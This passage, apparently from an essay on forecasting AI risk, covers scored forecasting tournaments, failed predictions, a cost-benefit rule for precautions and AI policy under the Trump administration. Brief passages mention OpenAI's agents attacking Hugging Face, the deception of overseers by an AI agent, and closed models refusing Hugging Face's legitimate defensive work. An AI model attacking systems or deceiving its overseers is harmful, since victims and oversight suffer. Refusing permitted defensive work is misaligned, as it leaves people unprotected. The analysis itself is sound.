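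Forecasters have now made such predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of short-term predictions). In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If no such event happens for decades, that should make people doubt the larger risks too.

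The same survey, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), collected estimates close to those the formula needs. It asked experts for the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. If only those two outcomes were possible, someone who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would get an overall risk of 2.8%, and someone who gave it a 50% chance would get 6%.

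The real experts thus react less strongly to a refuted limit than the hypothetical critic, for whom the risk rose 200-fold if the argument was unsound. This is mainly because the experts don't think limited AI is very safe. A critic who believes AI will remain a mere assistant, and concludes there is nothing to worry about, disagrees with them about both the necessity premise and the speed of progress.

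### Which past claims are comparable

Refuted claims about what AI cannot do should lower confidence in a new claim only if they resemble it. The most obvious test is whether they concern the same kind of ability. Models have solved Blocksworld puzzles that were said to be beyond them, which is good evidence about other problems that a model can work through in text and a program can check. It is much weaker evidence about loading a dishwasher, and weaker still about running a factory without people.

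It also matters whether the claim had a deadline. "AI won't do this by 2030" will be settled by then, but "LLMs will never do this" can only be refuted, never confirmed. If someone counts only settled claims, every claim without a deadline on the list will be a failure, however many others have not been refuted. Counting all the unrefuted ones as successes would be just as misleading, because some of them will fail later.

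Even when a prediction has a deadline, people can disagree about whether it came true. The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing ever-improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Silver's estimate still looks much too long, unless human forecasters have improved a great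 deal since 2024.

Claims about a particular method should be judged separately from claims about all machines. A success like o1's counts against predictions about what developers will build next, but not against a claim restricted to LLMs without extra training in reasoning. Claims that no test could refute, such as Searle's claim about understanding, should be left out of the comparison.

Most people have in mind a list of memorable claims rather than a complete set of comparable ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, includes a typical list: forecasters in a 2021 contest underestimated progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU, and experts in a 2022 survey, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay. These cases are real, but they are on the list because the forecasts failed. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous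 online archive, collects the opposite cases, in which people predicted that AI would do something it then didn't do. Someone who read only one of these lists would come away convinced that forecasters always err in the same direction.

A list of the past claims people remember can greatly overstate how often such claims fail. Suppose critics make 100 claims that AI will not do something within five years, and 20 of them fail. People remember 15 of the failures because they are embarrassing, but only four of the 80 claims that held up, because few people write about what a machine still cannot do. The remembered list then has 15 failures out of 19, a rate of 79%, when the true rate is 20%.

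Forecasters can exploit the same effect. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century forecaster, tried to predict the economy with ideas borrowed from Isaac Newton. According to Harford, the method worked rather badly, but Babson did very well by heavily advertising his more successful predictions.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

Writing the questions down first and then scoring all of them avoids a selective list. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions between June and October 2022. They could read and challenge one another's reasoning before finalizing their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

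Four of the outcomes concerned how well AI systems would do on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, so a higher figure means a better forecast.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
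| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is better evidence than any list of quotations, because the institute chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. But the four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. Someone who didn't foresee that improvement would have got every question wrong. The 2021 contest in *The AI Risk Spectrum* also covered MATH and MMLU, so treating it as separate evidence would partly count the same surprise twice.

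The forecasters expected too much of the green technologies in the tournament. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So technological limits don't always fall sooner than experts expect.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend. The questions favored both methods somewhat, since many were about rare events or things that change slowly. Still, a critic who says that a steadily improving ability is about to stop improving is rejecting a method that the tournament's forecasters couldn't beat.

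The institute found a correlation close to zero between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risks, and none of the results was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters was not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Failing to foresee the Olympiad medal therefore doesn't discredit someone's low estimate of existential risk, nor does foreseeing it support a high one. This fits the formula, in which the speed of progress and the resulting danger are separate quantities.

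### Forecasts since then

The institute's newer surveys suggest that experts still underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 the median panel expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. However, this four-year error in the forecast depends on only a few problems. According to a footnote, the test set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three of them.

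In the spring of 2026 the panel predicted METR's time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, at 3 hours 6 minutes. About four-fifths of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred before the survey closed.

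The same experts still expect AGI to take decades. The institute defined it, roughly, as an affordable system that outperforms a very good professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, put its arrival at 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The panel's forecasts on programming tests were repeatedly too low, so these dates may be too late. Those errors don't establish by how much, since a system could get excellent scores and still be unable to do most of a lawyer's job.

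Forecasters who expect rapid progress have done better on the tests. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's results in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most were worried about AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five tests. On one of them, FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on two other tests and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. They were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Annualised revenue at three leading AI companies reached $30.4 billion, almost double the forecast, while the share of Americans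 who named technology as the country's most important problem was about 0.6%, less than a third of the forecast.

This record is a reason to take fast-progress forecasters seriously when they predict that AI will pass a particular test within a year, but not a reason to adopt their views on disaster. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that highly capable machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and nothing that happened in 2025 could have tested that estimate. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the test results slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance.

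AI systems now make these forecasts too. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard that averages the predictions of four leading models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported that the models forecast a 0.47% chance by 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050, of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The panel's human experts had given 0.3% and 2%. The models' risk estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI capabilities six months later would be well above what each model expected. These forecasts are hardly independent of human opinion, because the models learned from what people write about AI risk, but they agree with the human experts' forecasts that more capable AI raises the risk without making catastrophe likely.

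### Predictions that AI did not meet

People who distrust every claimed limit have to account for the limits that lasted longer than expected. When a prediction that AI will soon do something fails, a limit has held, so that case should be counted alongside the failed dismissals.

Self-driving cars are the most familiar example. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but at the end of 2020 it had none. Other companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, so the limit was not permanent. But a critic who said in 2019 that cars would not drive themselves everywhere within five years would have been right, and many people were making decisions about jobs and roads over that period.

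Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made an equally famous mistake. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. In the fuller quotation given by The New Republic, he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, American radiologists are in great demand. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*. Radiology Business reported that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists by 2025 than in 2016.

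Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice to stop training people. Salaries and staff numbers show that the advice was bad, but not how accurately a program can read a scan, because a hospital may want more radiologists even if software helps with part of the work. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of image analysis and spoke too broadly, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. The first correction is reasonable. The second would be easier to accept with a new deadline, since anyone whose prediction hasn't come true yet can say that only the timing was wrong.

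*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a historical habit of placing human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the current year, so that the predicted date keeps receding. The median forecast in a survey of AI researchers published in 2018 was 2061, and by a 2023 survey it had moved to 2047. The researchers may have learned from real progress, or they may have returned to the old habit, since 2047 was 24 years away. The panel's 2050 and 2047 are also 24 and 21 years from 2026. The dates could still be right, but this coincidence is a reason not to treat agreement among surveys as strong confirmation.

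The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. He objects both to Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction and to the claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

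Ball is right that a job at an AI company gives nobody special knowledge of how likely extinction is, and that interviewers should have asked Hubinger where his number came from. His charge about AI insiders' predictions in general is harder to support, because nobody has counted them all and Hassabis's isn't due yet. Where people have checked, knowledge of AI doesn't seem to have made forecasts of its abilities worse. The tournament's experts gave the actual results on AI tests more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. But Musk and Hinton were both years too early about AI taking over whole jobs, and Ball's scepticism is best directed at predictions of that kind.

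### How far to lower confidence

The scored forecasts and the late arrivals suggest that past refutations should lower confidence in some limits more than in others. Limits have fallen faster than most experts expected on work that a system can do on a computer and a program can check, such as mathematics, programming and planning problems. A critic who is 90% sure that such a limit will last five years is probably overconfident. About 50%, as in the worked example, is more defensible, although no dataset yields that exact figure.

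Predictions that AI could not do physical work or take over whole occupations have held up better. Someone who says that AI will not be able to run a mine or a weapons factory without people for the next five years can point to driverless cars and radiology, where experts who predicted rapid change were wrong by years. The failed predictions about mathematics tests should lower this person's confidence only a little. Many extinction scenarios require physical abilities like these, whereas a cyberattack can do its damage entirely through computers.

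It also matters how far ahead the dismissal looks. Next month's agents will probably resemble today's, so a well-tested limit is good evidence about next month, even in programming, but poor evidence about 2035. A critic who cites one test result for both periods needs another argument for the later one. People who think AI is dangerous need more than a graph of rising capabilities to show that overcoming the limit would lead to disaster.

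## What does it cost to trust a limit that fails, or distrust one that holds?

A critic who loses confidence in a limit still has to decide whether to act. People may go without protection they need because they trust a limit that fails, or put resources into protection they don't need because they distrust one that holds. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm a failure could do, how many resources the protection takes and how well it works.

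### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L. A precaution would cost C and prevent a share e of the expected harm. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay C and still face the remaining risk, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × L. On average, the precaution saves more than it costs if

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

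Suppose the catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion would prevent a fifth of it. The precaution is then worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. The hypothetical critic whose estimate rose from 0.39% to 1.1% after reading about past limits should now support it. If the precaution cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 2.5%, and the critic should oppose it at either estimate.

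The critic put the risk at 2% if the argument for safety is unsound and at 1 in 10,000 if it is sound. If the argument is unsound, the $1 billion precaution prevents $4 billion of expected damage, so skipping it costs a net $3 billion. If the argument is sound, the precaution prevents only $20 million of expected damage, so taking it wastes $980 million. Wrongly trusting the argument is therefore about three times as expensive as wrongly distrusting it, and the critic should take the precaution if the chance that the argument is unsound is above about 25%. Even proving the argument unsound would not justify the $5 billion precaution, because it prevents at most $4 billion of expected damage.

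In arguments about AI policy, e can matter as much as p and L, though it usually gets less attention. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that if American companies "just pause all development", China will race ahead. If he is right, an American pause would prevent little of the harm, because someone else would take the same risk. It could also increase the danger if the country that took the lead were more careless. That objection applies to a unilateral pause, but not to measures such as better security at power stations.

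### How much evidence a claim needs

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point in 1953 about when scientists should accept a hypothesis. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

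Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists could report probabilities and leave other people to weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that deciding which probability the evidence supports is also a judgment scientists can get wrong.

Heather Douglas, who revived the subject in 2000, showed that such judgments begin long before anyone writes a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which growths were malignant. They had to choose between raising more false alarms, by counting doubtful growths as malignant, and missing more cancers, by counting them as benign. Someone deciding whether an ambiguous record shows an AI agent deceiving its overseers faces the same choice. In Douglas's view, the stakes affect how much evidence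 scientists should require, but they are not themselves evidence, so scientists may not simply believe whatever is safest or most convenient.

By this standard, the experiments from Bath and Darmstadt could be good enough to publish and still be far too weak to support the university's assurance that developers could deploy larger models "without safety concerns". The standard is just as demanding for someone who cites a few alarming tests to call for a worldwide halt, because a mistaken halt would be very expensive.

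### Bengio's case for precaution

Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun and has often debated AI risk with him. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argued that with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. He found that most arguments for that conclusion fell well short of this standard.

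Some people think human-level AI is impossible because AI systems only predict the next word or lack true intelligence. Bengio grants that they may not be intelligent in the way people are, but thinks safety depends on how well they solve problems and what goals they pursue. He sees no scientific reason to believe that human intelligence is the highest possible. A dangerous system would not need every human ability. If it matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, which could speed up work on the abilities it still lacked, including robotics.

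He agreed with people who think such AI is decades away that the chatbots of the time reasoned and planned worse than humans, and that closing the gap might need a breakthrough. But he pointed out that most AI researchers, including himself, had also thought anything like ChatGPT was decades away. He argued that governments should start work on laws, regulators and treaties before the danger is obvious, because these take years or decades to set up and nobody knows when the next such surprise will come.

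This is a good argument for starting work on institutions. It is a poor guide to how much to spend on them, because "we can't rule it out" is as true of a risk of 1 in 10,000 as of a risk of one in two. A year earlier Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, had offered a way to estimate the size of the risk. He asked readers for four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
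- B: given A, someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). With invented figures of 20% for A, 50% each for B and C, and 90% for D, it comes to 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 1.5%. A second reader, who trusts a capability limit enough to put A at 5%, gets just under 0.4% with the other figures unchanged. The two readers would disagree about the $1 billion precaution, since its threshold of 0.5% lies between their estimates.

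Bengio also suggested that giving a thousandth as many people access to such systems would cut the risk by a factor of almost a thousand, which would make e more than 99%. That could be right if most of the danger comes from many users who each add a little, but it would be far too optimistic if most of it comes from the developers, who would keep their access.

### Pascal's wager and unreliable probabilities

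Critics often compare arguments like Bengio's to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should live as if God exists, because heaven and hell are infinite stakes and even a small chance of them outweighs anything on earth. In the formula, an infinite L lowers the threshold to zero, so any precaution that might help is worth taking, whatever the sacrifice. The same reasoning also justifies opposite actions. Slowing AI down might prevent extinction, but so might speeding it up, if that leads to a cure for some future plague.

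Bengio replies that his argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or infinite losses. In a survey from late 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction, which is similar to many risks people insure against. The losses could be finite and still be unacceptable.

His reply rebuts the comparison with Pascal if the 5% estimate is at all reliable. At that probability, the precaution in the example would prevent $10 billion of expected damage for $1 billion. But researchers have no record of successful predictions about extinction, and the figure may not refer to extinction alone. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* describes a 2023 survey with the same median whose question also covered permanent disempowerment. Bengio trusts such figures about as much as economists' long-range forecasts. He thinks they are an important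 signal but not enough to settle policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor would give them less weight than that. They object to using these probabilities in policy partly on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a number nobody can check is not such a reason. This matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly, as a ban on companies publishing their models would. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

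The threshold rule can help identify such policies. Suppose serious estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, as Freitas Groff's did. For a precaution that prevents a fifth of a $1,000 billion loss, p × e × L then runs from $20 million to about $33 billion. If the precaution costs less than $20 million, people at both extremes should support it, and if it costs more than $33 billion, neither group should. They need to settle the probability only for precautions whose cost falls in between. That range is very wide and probably includes most of the policies people argue about. Very cheap precautions may also prevent much less than a fifth of the harm.

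Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reaches a similar position from experience with environmental politics. It doubts that AI agents act on motives of their own, but still treats the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for concern. It argues that supposedly new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that the useful responses are more readily available and less sweeping than either the alarmed or their critics assume.

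### When the warning comes too late

Waiting until a limit fails before preparing is often sensible, because if it never fails, no money is spent on preparation. But waiting works only if the time needed to prepare, called lead time, is no longer than the time between the first sign that the limit has failed and the harm. A city that needs three years to replace its control systems and expects one year of warning has to start two years before the first sign.

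Suppose there is a 50% chance that a limit will fail. The risk is 2% if it fails and zero if it holds. Taking the $1 billion precaution now prevents $2 billion of expected damage, for an average gain of $1 billion. If people wait and always get enough warning, they pay only when the limit fails, and the average gain rises to $1.5 billion. If they get enough warning only half the time, the average gain from waiting drops to $0.75 billion. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a timely warning is above two-thirds.

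The US government had very little warning of AI's new hacking abilities in spring 2026. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI policy at the time, described this in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interview he gave that July, soon after leaving office. Anthropic told the administration that its model Claude Mythos had new abilities to find and exploit security flaws. Krishnan said officials learned this a week or two before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme to let selected organisations use the model for defence, and felt caught by surprise. The vice president trusted Microsoft and Apple to look after themselves, but wanted to know who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana.

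A small water utility cannot do much in two weeks, because it has to find the money, hire someone who understands the equipment, and replace old software without cutting off the water. The administration got more time by slowing the release of some advanced models, and it has since asked companies to let it see such models before the public does. This helps as long as nobody else can release a comparable model. Krishnan himself says that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are very close to the best closed ones, so any extra time may be short.

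Legislation takes even longer. In the same interview, the host, lawyer John Quinn, pointed out that Congress has tried and failed for years to pass a national privacy law. Geoffrey Hinton recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act on AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His deadline may well be wrong, given his record on radiologists. But if it is even roughly right, Congress will act too late if it waits for clearer evidence.

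The case for acting early is stronger when the harm can't be undone. But precautions can also be hard to undo, since an agency with staff and powers rarely closes when a danger turns out to be imaginary. Bengio's *FAQ* refers to a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing course is difficult. The dilemma is a reason to prefer precautions that people can drop later, such as a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

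### What a false alarm costs

A precaution causes losses whether or not the danger is real. If it isn't, people get little or nothing in return, and some of the losses are much larger than the expense of running a regulator.

The largest loss from slowing down is probably what AI could have done in the meantime. Bengio accepts that a slowdown could delay a cure for cancer, but thinks this is better than risking everyone's life to get it sooner. Counting lives makes the comparison less one-sided. About 60 million people die each year. If a slowdown delays by one year treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 600,000 more people die. With eight billion people alive, the slowdown saves that many on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points. A slowdown that removes a fifth of the risk would therefore be worth it, counting only people alive today,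 if the risk is above roughly 1 in 2,700. People who think the risk is lower than that can oppose the slowdown out of concern for human life, and Bengio's remark that such arguments often come from rich people with money in AI is not a rebuttal of their reasoning.

In Law Disrupted, Krishnan uses nuclear power and medicine to show the harm slow approval can do. American regulators licensed more than a dozen reactors between 2012 and 2018, contrary to his claim that none had won approval in the more than thirty years before the current administration. Companies finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, so a lack of approval is not what stopped the others. His other example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can take years to approve a drug. Bengio uses medicine to argue the opposite, citing thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in the late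 1950s and early 1960s. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to rush its approval. Slow approval can cause deaths by delaying a good drug or prevent them by delaying a dangerous one, and the agency usually can't tell in advance which kind it is reviewing.

A precaution can also weaken the people it is meant to protect. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use the leading closed models to defend itself. According to Krishnan, the models refused because the work looked like hacking, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model, which worked well. Krishnan wants more American open models and uses the story to argue for them. It is still a real example of a false alarm, because the filters that keep attackers from using these models also blocked a victim during an attack. METR thinks similar filters would have hindered the attackers too,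 so the lesson is about how to design filters and who should be able to bypass them.

Safety rules can also gradually concentrate the market, because a large company can hire lawyers to deal with them, while a start-up may not be able to afford to. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a post on X from 13 September 2026 in which Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, and of wanting their preferred evaluators to police competitors who are not even at the frontier. Sacks has invested in technology companies, but the concern doesn't depend on his motives. His own solution has a similar problem, because he told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree with each other not to build it, and antitrust law exists to prevent market leaders from agreeing on what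 to sell.

Bengio would let governments restrict the release of powerful open models, but he takes the danger of concentrated power seriously. The few organisations able to train the best models already stand to gain immense power, so he proposes requiring them to have independent scientists and members of the public on their boards. It is far from clear whether such board members could stand up to a company's management and investors.

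If the incumbents also write the rules, the public may bear the burden of regulation and get little safety from it. LeCun has accused AI companies of seeking this kind of regulatory capture, and a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress gives critics some support. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the draft would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking a product does not excuse the company from liability below it, so Zeteo is unfair to describe this as permission to kill up to 50 people. But *AI #191*, from thezvi, a newsletter usually sympathetic to warnings about AI, also calls the draft weaker than a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act. Industry self-regulation would carry the same risk. Krishnan praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis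 for an organisation run by the leading developers, and compared it to the film industry's system for rating its own films.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people talk about what AI might decide to do on its own, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October 2026, complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines has prepared audiences to respond this way, and that critics should challenge the framing before they argue over the numbers.

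Ball is persuasive about the interview, but it is harder to show that the alarm draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that it does, and Bengio observes that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet so that people can concentrate on child labour. The Contrarian itself reports that the latest wave of alarm led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation and produced new action in states and cities. Legislators could use some of that action to deal with present harms too.

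Fear can also damage the law. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then find that they have harmed themselves once the fear fades. No democracy has yet done this because of AI. The risk is a reason to prefer ordinary laws enforced by courts over powers that one official can use at will. The risk grows with the estimated danger, so people who predict extinction within a few years should be especially careful about what they ask governments to do.

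### The White House after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Two days later Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said that according to these narratives, one leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, five American companies were competing closely, their models had similar scores, and they kept overtaking one another. He added that AI was "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still had to give models their goals, prompt them heavily and check the results. Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven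 wrong".

Only part of Sacks's argument relied on a capability limit. He mentioned AI's inability to set its own goals mainly to argue that people would keep their jobs. His case against a takeover was mostly about competition, and he acknowledged that the situation could change. Krishnan's claim was much stronger and had much less support. One disappointing model can refute a prediction that AGI would arrive by August 2025, but hardly anyone had predicted that. Progress had not stopped either, since GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.1 on the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

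Along with these statements went a policy of spreading American AI as widely as possible. In September 2025 Krishnan told an audience in Washington that the world should use American chips and models, that the US was selling China only older chips such as Nvidia's H20, and that California should not set the rules for AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025). Asked how to tell who was winning the race with China, he answered that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). That measure makes sense if AI will improve steadily and many countries will buy it, but much less if the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, because every advanced chip sold to a rival might then help that rival build it first.

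GPT-5 did not produce this policy, however. The White House had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before the release, and Krishnan says the administration took office in January convinced that its predecessor had worried too much about existential risk. The apparent failure of the AGI forecasts gave officials another reason for what they were already doing. No public evidence suggests that they would have chosen differently if GPT-5 had been better.

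Sacks continued to oppose the warnings in 2026. In January he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with abandoning the race for AI dominance (Fortune, 2026). In August he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving licence offices known for their long queues (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In 2025 he had described five vigorous competitors, but by September 2026 he saw a "duopoly on frontier intelligence". He noted that the two companies claimed their lead was widening because their AI was helping to improve itself. If that is true, it is part of the pattern whose absence he had cited as proof that the doomers were wrong. He told both companies to slow down if what they saw in the lab scared them, but he also told CBS News that the risks were manageable and that public concern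 was "becoming a panic".

By July 2026 Krishnan was no longer suggesting that progress had stalled. In Law Disrupted he said "we are riding this exponent", expected models to keep improving, and called the next 18 months to two years critical. He still opposed licensing and long approvals, and said the action plan had recognised the risks from the start. He defended the decision to slow some releases, arguing that a government can dislike red tape and still protect national infrastructure.

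Nobody has shown that the administration's confidence in 2025 caused serious harm, and the officials may be right that AGI is further away than the companies say. But to threaten a water plant, the model that surprised the government in spring 2026 only had to be very good at finding software flaws, which does not require AGI. About eight months passed between Krishnan's post and the announcement of Mythos, long enough for many utilities to replace vulnerable equipment. Human hackers were already attacking such equipment, so replacing it would have been worthwhile whatever officials believed about AGI.

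## What do people say when the limit they cited falls?

By July 2026 Sriram Krishnan no longer suggested that AI progress had stalled, but he still opposed licensing AI models. Arthur Samuel likewise remained confident in 1981 after granting that machines were catching up with the brain in complexity. People who keep a conclusion after losing a reason for it may be dodging the evidence, or they may have had better reasons all along. Readers need a way to tell which is true in order to decide how far to trust those people's next argument.

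### Five kinds of response

Someone whose claimed limit has fallen can respond in roughly five ways, and many people combine several of them.

| Response | Example | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | A critic who was 90% sure that a limit would last is only 50% sure about the next one | Nearly always, if the change is about the right size |
| Redefine the ability or the system | Kambhampati's group called o1 a "large reasoning model", so its success did not count against LLMs | The new definition also says what will happen in cases nobody has tested |
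| Name another missing ability | LeCun granted that LLMs are good at mathematics and code, but said that AI does not create new knowledge | The harm in question really requires the newly named ability |
| Move to a different premise | Samuel gave up the argument from complexity but kept his conclusion | The new premise can support the conclusion without the old one |
| Question the evidence | Good Judgment objected to the comparison in which AI caught up with superforecasters | The critic would have raised the same objection to a result they liked |

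Each time a critic decides that a task never needed real reasoning after all, they add to the list of things an AI could do without it. People seldom notice that this weakens the argument that AI is safe because it can't really reason. If planning, programming and finding software flaws don't need real reasoning, a system without it can do all three, and its lack of real reasoning no longer protects anyone from hacking.

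### Tetlock's experts and Lakatos's planets

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and asked them to explain. Few simply said they had been wrong. Some argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had upset it. Others said they had almost been right, that they were merely early, or that they had made the right mistake because the opposite one would have been worse. Experts whose forecasts came true rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

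Any one of these excuses may be correct. Hinton said he was wrong about the timing of AI in radiology but not the direction. Tetlock often heard this defence, and Hinton may yet be right. So Tetlock used a measure that did not require him to judge each excuse. Before the outcome was known, he asked experts how likely that outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Their answers implied how much they should change their minds afterwards.

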